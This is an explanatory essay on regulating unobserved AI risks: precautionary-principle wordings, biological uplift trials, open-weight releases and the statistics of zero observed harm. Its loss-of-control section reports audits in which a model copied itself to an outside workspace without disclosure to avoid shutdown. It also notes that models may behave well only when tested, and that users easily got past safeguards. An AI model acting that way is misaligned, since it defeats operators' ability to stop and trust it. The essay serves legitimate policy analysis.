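# Regulating AI risks that have not been observed: the case for precaution and its limits

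## What the precautionary principle says and why AI regulation raises it

The precautionary principle is a family of rules based on the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against a serious threat. Sweden and West Germany wrote early versions into environmental law around 1970, and governments later applied the idea to food safety and public health. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem of uncertainty because some of the harms that researchers fear most from it are unobserved risks, meaning that there is an argument or some indirect evidence for them but no recorded case.

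Some people think that a harm nobody has seen cannot justify a law. The legal scholar Dickinson argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protect established firms and suppress experimentation. Others answer that a law passed after the harm appears comes too late. The European Environment Agency cites asbestos and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that thinned the ozone layer, hazards that people learned of only when they could no longer prevent irreversible damage. The same disagreement surrounded the 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models.

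### Three wordings

The precautionary principle has no agreed text. Academic work had found at least 19 definitions by 2004, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. Three documents come up repeatedly, but they call for quite different things.

The oldest of them is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures.

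In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. They wanted a firmer version of the precautionary principle because, in their view, ordinary risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what injured them (SEHN, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and says the proponent of the activity "should bear the burden of proof".

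The third document, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), is official guidance on how the Commission meant to use the principle. The European Union's treaty already based environmental policy on the principle but did not define it. Under the guidance, officials begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If that evaluation leaves the risk uncertain but gives "reasonable grounds for concern", politicians may decide to act or to do nothing. Funding research or warning the public also counts as a precautionary response.

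| Wording | What sets it off | What it demands | Who has to supply the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 15, United Nations, 1992 | A threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Governments may not delay cost-effective measures for lack of full certainty | No provision |
| Wingspread Statement, SEHN, 1998 | A threat of harm to health or the environment, with no minimum size | Precautionary measures, after an open process that examines all alternatives, including no action | The proponent of the activity |
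| Communication, European Commission, 2000 | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | A political decision; any measure must be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and stay open to review | The producer in some cases, but not as a general rule |

### Three strengths

People who argue about the precautionary principle are often defending or attacking rules of different strength. Under the mildest rules, such as Principle 15, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. A government can't reject a measure just because nobody has proved the harm yet, but it can still reject it for other reasons, such as that it costs too much or would not work.

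A stronger rule is that uncertainty justifies action. The European Court of Justice applied it in 1998, when it ruled on the ban on British beef exports during the "mad cow disease" epidemic. The court held that where a risk to human health is uncertain, European institutions may take protective measures without waiting until its reality and seriousness "become fully apparent". This permits action, whereas the Wingspread participants' wording, that measures "should be taken", is closer to a duty.

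The most demanding rule requires makers to prove that their products are safe. Many countries already apply it to medicines, pesticides and food additives. The European Commission describes such laws as treating a product as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Wingspread group wanted to apply the rule to human activities in general, while the Commission wanted to decide case by case. Most experts seem to side with the Commission, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found broad agreement that the principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. A government can therefore accept the precautionary principle and still reject a licensing scheme for AI.

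Critics object to both the mild and the strong versions of the principle. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel reports their charge that the principle is vacuous if it means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, and irrational if it makes precaution compulsory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the second objection, arguing that a strong principle forbids everything, including regulation. The first objection seems overstated for AI, because some people do claim that an unseen harm can never justify a law, and the mild rule denies that claim. But the critics are right that the mild rule does not help anyone choose between a ban, a testing duty and a research grant.

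All three documents were written with the environment or health in mind, and the OECD notes that use of the principle outside environmental policy is contested. A biological catastrophe made easier by AI would threaten human health, so the Wingspread and Commission wordings cover it, but they would have to be extended to cover political manipulation by AI. The principle also excludes imaginary dangers, because it requires some scientific examination before it applies. The Commission never specified how much evidence is enough, and commentators have criticised it for that.

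### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Uncertain" has a narrower meaning in decision theory than in ordinary speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three states of knowledge, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a history of hazards that regulators addressed too late, gives an example of each.

- **Risk:** people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Asbestos has been a risk in this sense since about 1965, when its link to lung disease and cancer was well understood.
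- **Uncertainty:** people know the possible outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. From 1969 scientists knew that antibiotics in animal feed might produce resistance in humans, without knowing how likely this was.
- **Ignorance:** people do not know all the possible outcomes. Before 1974 nobody regulating CFCs had damage to the ozone layer on the list.

Knowledge about a hazard can change. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos dust causes, was an unknown hazard until 1959 and became a known risk within a decade.

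Risk, uncertainty and ignorance call for different responses. A government can respond to a risk with ordinary preventive measures, such as keeping workers away from asbestos dust. It can respond to uncertainty by reducing exposure before the probabilities are known. Under ignorance, there is no specific harm to target, so the European Environment Agency recommends broad defences: long-term monitoring, a variety of technologies so that society does not depend on one, and attention to warning properties, such as a chemical's persistence in the environment.

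How much proof to require is a separate choice. The agency describes a scale that runs from the Commission's "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law. A government that insists on the criminal standard will rarely act on risks that are not well documented, and the public is harmed when that government is wrong. Under a low standard, producers and users bear the burden of mistaken restrictions. Scientific evidence cannot determine which standard is preferable, and the agency rightly treats the choice as political.

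### Acting early and acting late

The power to control a technology may shrink while regulators wait for better evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in its life a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

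The second half of the dilemma has a political cause as well as a technical one. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that once a technology is widely used, some groups have an interest in keeping it as it is. He gives cars as an example of late regulation, since governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they began to clean them up.

Parson does not think the dilemma is fatal, and forty years of regulatory history support him. Regulators did catch up with air pollution, largely because the pollutants were familiar even where the machines were new. Nuclear power and civil aviation are better tests, since their worst failures are rare and hard to calculate in advance. Engineers in both fields built in several layers of protection, and the danger was concentrated in a limited number of installations run by technically competent operators.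 But Parson says catching up late works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. He also finds management hardest for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted decisions that people can correct, which meant keeping several options open, avoiding dependence on any one technology, and preferring systems that tolerate mistakes. He did not conclude that governments should always regulate early. His advice counts equally against releasing something that nobody can take back and passing a law that nobody can repeal.

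*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related problem for AI, the "evidence dilemma". A policymaker who acts early, on weak evidence, may introduce an ineffective or even harmful measure and entrench it, while one who waits for strong evidence may leave society exposed. This version puts more emphasis than Collingridge's on the damage a premature rule can do. The report is a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, so anyone who cites it as a call for regulation or for patience is adding their own judgement.

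Only developers have some of the evidence. They know what data went into a model and which safety problems came up during development, and they keep much of this inside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still called for governments to set up reporting by the leading developers. Regulators can therefore wait a long time for evidence that already exists.

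### Why AI is a hard case

Other technologies have posed the dilemma of control, but three features of AI make it sharper.

Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. When Bengio and colleagues closed their evidence in December 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Laws aimed at frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore have to cover systems whose abilities keep changing. Some existing rules identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to raise performance by using more computing power when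 the model answers a question, which such a threshold doesn't count.

AI is also a general-purpose tool with many unrelated uses, so a limit on it limits all of them. A ban on asbestos removes one material, and builders can look for substitutes. By contrast, a few AI models underlie applications in medicine, finance, education and many other fields. The same biological knowledge that worries a security official may be useful to a student or a vaccine researcher. But a fault in one widely used model can also appear in every application built on it.

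The last feature is that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Many developers keep them private and let people use the model over the internet, where the company can watch for misuse, repair faults and close accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Researchers can examine the model independently, hospitals can run it without sending patients' data to another company, and people with little money can adapt it to a language that large firms neglect. But users can also remove the safeguards. A hosting site may delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but it cannot delete the copies that others have already saved.

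Publishing a model's weights therefore immediately makes the model harder to control. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so before release only a few well-equipped companies hold the weights, much as nuclear risk is concentrated in a few plants. After release, copies may be anywhere. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a worrying ability in the leading closed models will be available for download within about a year, unless developers hold it back or a law stops them.

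### The approval rule

An approval rule could require developers to get the government's permission before publishing the weights of any model with expert-level ability in biology, while letting them offer the same model over the internet without approval. The rule would focus on biology because in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after testing them and being unable to rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons.

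Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule costs society $10 billion a year in lost benefits, such as research and products that would have relied on the unpublished weights. Suppose also that the catastrophe it guards against would cost $10 trillion, and that the rule removes 20% of the risk. The other 80% would remain because, for example, a developer abroad might publish a similar model or an attacker might succeed without one.

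Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before they publish it is a demanding form of precaution. Like the licensing of medicines, it puts the burden of proof on the maker. But a medicine goes through trials for a stated use, whereas a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses to test, and developers cannot foresee every way it might fail. Depending on what the approving office accepts as proof, the requirement could amount to a ban on publication.

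The threat itself is uncertain in the narrow sense. People can describe the outcome they fear, but they have no past cases from which to work out its probability. The example therefore gives the cost of the rule, the cost of the catastrophe and the size of the rule's effect, but not the yearly chance of the catastrophe.

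## Stating the risk so that evidence can count for or against it

The approval rule responds to the worry that a published AI model will help somebody cause a biological catastrophe. Nobody can check this worry until a regulator specifies who would use which model, what steps they would take, what harm would result, and what the model would add to the means people already have.

### The parts of a precautionary rule

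In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the principle has the same three parts. The damage condition describes the harm an activity might do. The knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The remedy is what people should do once both conditions are met.

For the approval rule, the damage condition is a biological attack carried out with the help of a published model and costing $10 trillion (an invented figure). The remedy is government approval before publication. The rule still lacks a knowledge condition, so its supporters and opponents could argue about it without noticing that they want different amounts of evidence.

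Setting out the three parts also makes it easier to see whether the proposed rule addresses the harm. The approval rule does not cover hosted models, so evidence that novices get dangerous advice from hosted chatbots is not by itself a reason to adopt it. If difficulty obtaining supplies would stop most attackers, controls on materials and gene synthesis might do more good.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99, 2002), a European court partly settled how much evidence is enough. The Council of the European Union had banned several antibiotics from animal feed over the suspected risk of resistance in humans. Pfizer, which made one of them, argued that the European institutions had made errors in assessing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a United Nations Environment Programme case summary. Its press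 release of September 2002 confirmed that the ban stood.

*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, quotes the test the court applied. The institutions did not need conclusive scientific evidence that the risk was real or that its effects would be serious. But they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They first had to assess how likely and how serious the harm would be.

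The judgment gives no figure for how probable the harm must be, and it concerned a farm product. Applied to AI, the same test would probably let a government act on trials in which a model helped novices with part of the work an attack would require, even if nobody had ever attempted one, but it would not let a government act on a scenario alone.

### What the model adds

Much of what a model can explain about biology is already in textbooks and on websites. Regulators therefore need to know its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating this. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk,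 considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, including the one on biological weapons. They concluded only that these six did not by themselves demonstrate an added risk, not that they were wrong.

A critic could complain that no future risk can meet this standard, but would be only partly right. Kapoor and colleagues did find a considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were using to make fake sexual images of real women and men, but by then there were many victims. Researchers can also find evidence of added risk before any attack, by measuring how much a model helps volunteers with similar but harmless work. The framework is weaker for dangers that nobody has thought of, which Kapoor and colleagues admit it leaves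 out, and they set AI takeover aside altogether. The standard also becomes impossible to meet if officials read "no evidence of added risk" as "no added risk".

The choice of baseline probably causes more trouble in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of Bengio and colleagues' assessment, warned that many additions, each small compared with what came before, could add up to an unacceptably dangerous technology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated the effect of Beam, the company's new open-weight model, on biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam changed little relative to comparable open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open-weight models. The lowest scored 48%, and even a score of 31% would beat the median expert. Beam therefore added almost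 nothing to what the other models could do, but the 13 together may have added a good deal to what people could do before any of them existed.

An office running the approval rule would need two baselines: the same model offered over the internet with its safeguards, which the rule allows, and the open-weight models already in circulation. If beating the median expert on such a test counts as expert-level ability, at least 13 models with that ability can no longer be recalled. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines. Even a good comparison on the day of release is not enough, because users can later train an open model further and weaken its protections.

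### The biology claim, link by link

With these baselines, the claim behind the approval rule might run as follows. A person without laboratory training uses a newly published model to carry out a biological attack on a catastrophic scale, and could not have done so with the internet and the models already available. Five things have to go the attacker's way:

- **Intent:** somebody wants to cause mass harm and chooses biology as the means.
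- **Advice:** the model gives correct help that the attacker can follow.
- **Materials:** the attacker obtains supplies and equipment without anyone stepping in.
- **Hands-on work:** the attacker makes the advice work in a laboratory.
- **Spread:** the result does catastrophic harm in spite of the public health response.

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its links, each estimated assuming the earlier ones held. If any link is very unlikely, so is the whole chain. If a model makes one link 1.4 times as likely and the others stay the same, the catastrophe becomes 1.4 times as likely.

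Researchers cannot learn an attacker's intent by testing a model, or ethically run an experiment on spread, so they have concentrated on advice and hands-on work.

The risk also depends on who the attacker is. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Organised groups can pool their skills, and insiders can get around many of the usual checks. The main trials recruited novices, so they may understate how much a model helps attackers with some training.

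### Whether models give useful advice

The early experiments were fairly reassuring. As Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy over the internet alone, which could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND had teams plan attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference in the plans' viability. Both studies came out in 2024 and tested models from 2023 or earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

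By 2025, models were beating specialists on written tests. Chan and colleagues report that the best model correctly answered 43.8% of the practical laboratory problems in the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. A high score on a test like this shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice can get it from the model.

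In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models help novices with computer-based biology problems. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems, some for up to 13 hours, with either several models from the first half of 2025 or the internet alone. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts limited to the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

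The size of the effect deserves some caution. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 typically did one programming task each. Everyone knew which condition they were in. Still, smaller trials by Anthropic had found an effect in the same direction, and they contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025.

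Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This weakens the case for treating open and hosted models differently, at least with the hosted safeguards of 2025, because publishing a model's weights adds less risk if the hosted version already gives the advice.

Reflection AI ran a very small trial with newer models. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and they had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous piece of laboratory work. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. The average was higher for Kimi, at 6.6 against 0.4, almost entirely because one participant scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion seems too strong, since the trial had no internet-only group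 and nobody did any laboratory work. A trial of 20 people also could not rule out an occasional success, and one success could be enough for a catastrophe.

### Whether the advice works in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for parts of the dangerous work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters companies normally use to catch dangerous requests, which is closer to what a user of open weights would have.

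Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five people (6.6%) without them. The models had no detectable effect, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

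That range is consistent with the mid-2025 models having made no difference to a novice's chances, or having doubled them, but it is hard to reconcile with a tripling. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials from outside or join the tasks into one continuous project.

Experts disagree about why so many participants failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by working in a laboratory. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) attribute some of the failures to the models. They re-examined the chat logs and notebooks from one task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with access to models as requesting the right materials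 for it, but only 29 of them used a workable combination and method. Twelve people succeeded, or 21% of the 56 and 41% of the 29. The 41% may overstate how often the others would have succeeded with a workable plan, because people who planned the work correctly may also have been better at doing it.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find larger effects. Another SecureBio group, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, inexperience would offer little protection. They base this on their own years in laboratories, not on a trial. Automation may also make inexperience less of an obstacle. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled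 DNA from instructions that an OpenAI model had written.

But newer models still make mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests how well models plan routine DNA experiments. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and left 14 of 50 planning tasks unsolved after ten attempts at each. It rarely lacked basic knowledge. Most of the fatal errors were ones an experienced biologist would routinely catch but a novice presumably would not.

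Laboratory evidence goes out of date quickly. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were at least six months old when the results appeared in February 2026, and most are now about a year and a half old. Medicine has the same difficulty, and the most careful method tends to give the most dated results. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial of a medical language model tested one that was 21 months old, while the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review, tested one that was three months old.

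These studies probably make the claim more than conjecture in the *Pfizer* sense, because they show that models can supply much of the advice. They are less useful for judging the approval rule, because none of them compares novices using an open-weight model with novices using the same model behind a company's safeguards, which is the difference the rule would make.

### A claim about losing control

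Some researchers fear that people will permanently lose control of an AI system. In this scenario, the AI system takes the place of the attacker. Bengio and colleagues divide the risk into three questions: whether a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, whether it has a propensity to use them, and whether its deployment gives it the opportunity to do serious damage.

Researchers can measure many of the capabilities one at a time. Bengio and colleagues reported tests in which models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new computers, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Those results date from early 2026 or before, and researchers need to repeat the tests with current models. Deployment is the easiest part to check, because a regulator can find out which systems have access to power grids or financial networks and what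 they may do there without human approval.

Claims about propensity are harder to state in a testable form. Reflection AI ran 320 simulated audits of Beam in 16 situations. In each situation, the model had a task and could weaken some control over itself, though the task did not require it. Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight of its actions. But it committed clear violations in about 30% of the audits on unauthorised persistence, meaning attempts to keep running after an authorised stop. All of these violations occurred in one situation, where Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job and began copying itself to an outside workspace without disclosing this. Its written reasoning usually included a statement that such copying was not allowed.

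Reflection AI points out that the audits do not establish whether Beam could defeat real controls. Low scores are also ambiguous, because several other models scored zero in the same situation when they did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work, and a more capable version might notice. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so they may behave well in an audit but not in real use.

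Nobody can measure in advance whether a system would stay out of control while people tried to stop it, or how much harm would follow. Researchers cannot test the last step of the biology claim either, but past epidemics give them some idea of how disease spreads, whereas loss of control has no comparable record. The baseline for marginal risk also has to change to the AI systems already in use, because people without AI have no AI to lose control of.

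### Claims that are too loose or too narrow

A claim such as "open models could enable bioterrorism" is too loose if its supporters can keep it whatever happens. When novices fail in a trial, supporters can reply that trained people would have succeeded, or that next year's model will do better. Either reply may be true, but each is a new claim that needs its own evidence, and a regulator should get it in writing before the next trial. Sceptics can also change their claims to avoid contrary evidence. When models beat experts on written tests, a sceptic can say that the real barrier is laboratory work. If a laboratory trial then shows an effect, the sceptic can say that the real barrier is obtaining materials.

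A claim can also be too narrow, covering only what has already happened. "An attacker has killed people with the help of a published model" is easy to check, but a government that waited for it to become true would be acting after the model's weights had spread too widely to recall. Less obviously, a claim is too narrow if it applies only to the particular models tested in a finished trial. A government that accepted only that kind of evidence would always be regulating older models.

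For the approval rule, a claim between these extremes might be that people without laboratory training complete a set of harmless stand-in tasks at least twice as often with the new model, its safeguards removed, as with the internet and existing open models. The approving office could test this before publication, and the result could support or contradict the claim. The office would need separate evidence about intent, materials and spread, and a second trial for people with some training. If as few participants finished as in 2025, it would also need many more than 153 participants, or easier tasks.

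## Working out what an absence of observed harm shows

Nobody has yet caused a biological catastrophe with the help of an AI model. Opponents of the approval rule can cite this record, and supporters can reply that it is too short to show much. Which side is right depends largely on the size of the yearly risk they are arguing about.

### What a quiet record rules out

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability, p, every year. The probability of n years in a row without one is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians exclude a value of p at 95% confidence if it would have given the observed record a probability below 5%. The highest value they cannot exclude is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 63% for three years. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore barely compatible with a risk high enough to cause one in most years.

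Small chances take far longer to exclude. On the invented figures for the approval rule, the rule's expected benefit equals its cost if the yearly chance of harm is 0.5%. Excluding that chance would take about 598 years without observed harm.

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report an operation with no deaths so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after n operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon who operates on 300 patients without a complication can therefore bring the limit down to 1%. A government can't add cases this way, because it has only one history to observe and gets only one more year of it at a time.

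Counting uses instead of years does not lower the yearly risk compatible with AI's record, even though people use AI so often. If people used AI models a billion times during three years without observed harm, the highest chance of harm per use compatible with that record is about three in a billion. At a third of a billion uses a year, this gives the same 63% chance of harm each year.

The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful, because the models keep changing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which analyses the loss of human control over AI, treats catastrophe as a hazard that rises with capability and builds up for as long as a capable model is in use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe was 0.5% in the first year, 2% in the second and 8% in the third. Three years without a catastrophe would still have been 90% likely, but if the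 chance kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 32% in the fourth year. The chance could also fall, if defences improve faster than models do.

The years when models could not help much with biology are therefore a poor guide to the years ahead. If we count only from 2025, when models were already beating specialists on written tests, the record covers less than two years, which is too short to rule out a 78% yearly chance of harm.

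### Comparing rival claims

These limits are the highest values consistent with the record, not estimates. Bayes' rule makes better use of the same record by comparing rival claims. It multiplies the odds of one claim against another by the ratio of the record's probability under the first claim to its probability under the second. The table shows how likely a record with no observed harm is under three claims, again assuming a constant chance.

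| Claimed yearly chance | 3 quiet years | 10 quiet years | 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.606 |
| 5% | 0.857 | 0.599 | 0.006 |
| 30% | 0.343 | 0.028 | Practically zero |

Someone who at first thought annual catastrophe risks of 30% and 0.5% equally plausible should give the higher figure a probability of only 26% after three years without a catastrophe, and 3% after ten. But someone who thought 0.5% and zero equally plausible should lower the probability of the 0.5% figure only from 50% to 49.6% after three such years. Years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence against predictions of frequent catastrophes but very weak evidence against predictions of rare ones.

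Bayes' rule needs a starting point, called a prior, and with a short record the prior largely determines the answer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists use in scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 1.8%. The old agent had caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. An analyst who bases the prior on experience with the old agent gets an upper limit of 0.11%, about one-sixteenth as high.

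Choosing a prior that looks neutral does not solve the problem, because there are several and they give different answers. If an analyst starts by treating every yearly chance from zero to 100% as equally plausible, then after three years without a catastrophe, the estimated chance of one next year is 20%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 12.5%. An analyst who started with an estimate of 0.5%, held as firmly as if it came from seeing one catastrophe in 200 years, would still estimate about 0.5%.

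Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit as the test's false-positive rate made the danger look smaller, giving her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder instead of the 5.3% implied by their best estimate of that rate. In AI policy, the same mistake would more often exaggerate the danger, since a government that took 63% as its estimate would find almost any restriction worthwhile.

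### Better evidence than silence

When catastrophes are too rare to count, people can sometimes estimate their frequency from smaller events of the same kind. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe. But as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones occur by modeling how frequency falls with size.

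Nobody knows of a similar relation between small AI accidents and large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But the trend line would describe current technology, and the worry is about later systems.

Near misses and warnings can be more informative than a run of successes. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. By the formula above, nine successes could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per launch.

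Researchers can also test single links in the chain, as the 2025 laboratory trial did, and repeat the test as often as their budget allows. Few novices finished that trial, but researchers could still compare the groups, which they cannot do with the record of actual attacks.

The same arithmetic applies to such tests when the failure is rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an "empty-tail artifact", in which researchers see no failures because they ran too few trials, and a graph of the results looks the same as it would if the failures had stopped.

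*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows mathematically that a single failure can be much more informative than a clean result. Suppose testers run 520 trials to find out whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts or once in 20,000. If they see no harmful answers, the odds of the lower rate rise by less than 3%. If they see one, the odds of the higher rate nearly double. A failure that testers can reproduce is even stronger evidence. If their method has a 1% false-positive rate, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by 100.

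Combining the links in a pathway into one estimate is harder than testing each link. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes multiplying the probabilities along a pathway as an accounting identity, which holds whatever the numbers are, and not as a risk estimate. Engineers at nuclear plants use fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause it. For catastrophic AI risk, however, experts often dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when analysts multiply several upper limits, the pessimism compounds and the product is more pessimistic than its "95%" label suggests.

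Incident reports would help to document events between harmless use and catastrophe, but the existing ones are patchy. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the AI Incident Database draws its cases from news reports, so it contains what journalists found newsworthy. They also find a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how people with harmful aims actually use AI. Companies can find far more when they search. Parekh reports in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026) that by September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for.

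### Catastrophes that leave no observers

For the very worst catastrophes, some researchers think even a long record without one is misleading. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people can only observe a past that humanity survived. Geologists will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because such an impact would have left nobody alive to find it.

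In their simplest model, P is the chance that a catastrophe happened during some past period, and Q is the chance that humanity would survive it. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If a giant volcanic eruption has a P of 0.5 over a million years and a Q of 0.1, that share is about 9%, so people who judged by their own past would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the absence of a catastrophe that nobody could survive is no evidence that such a catastrophe is unlikely.

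The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim of a bias (Thomas, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, 2024). In the comments on Rose's post about the paper (2024), Trammell defends Thomas's view by comparing extinction to rain. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is either 50% or zero, and the two are equally plausible beforehand. People alive in the second year should lower the probability of the dangerous case to one-third, just as they would lower the probability that they live in a rainy place after one dry day. On this view, the mistake is to use past frequency as the estimate, which would also wrongly put the chance of rain at zero wherever none had yet fallen. The commenters did not rule out that the bias might reappear under an unusual choice of which observers to count.

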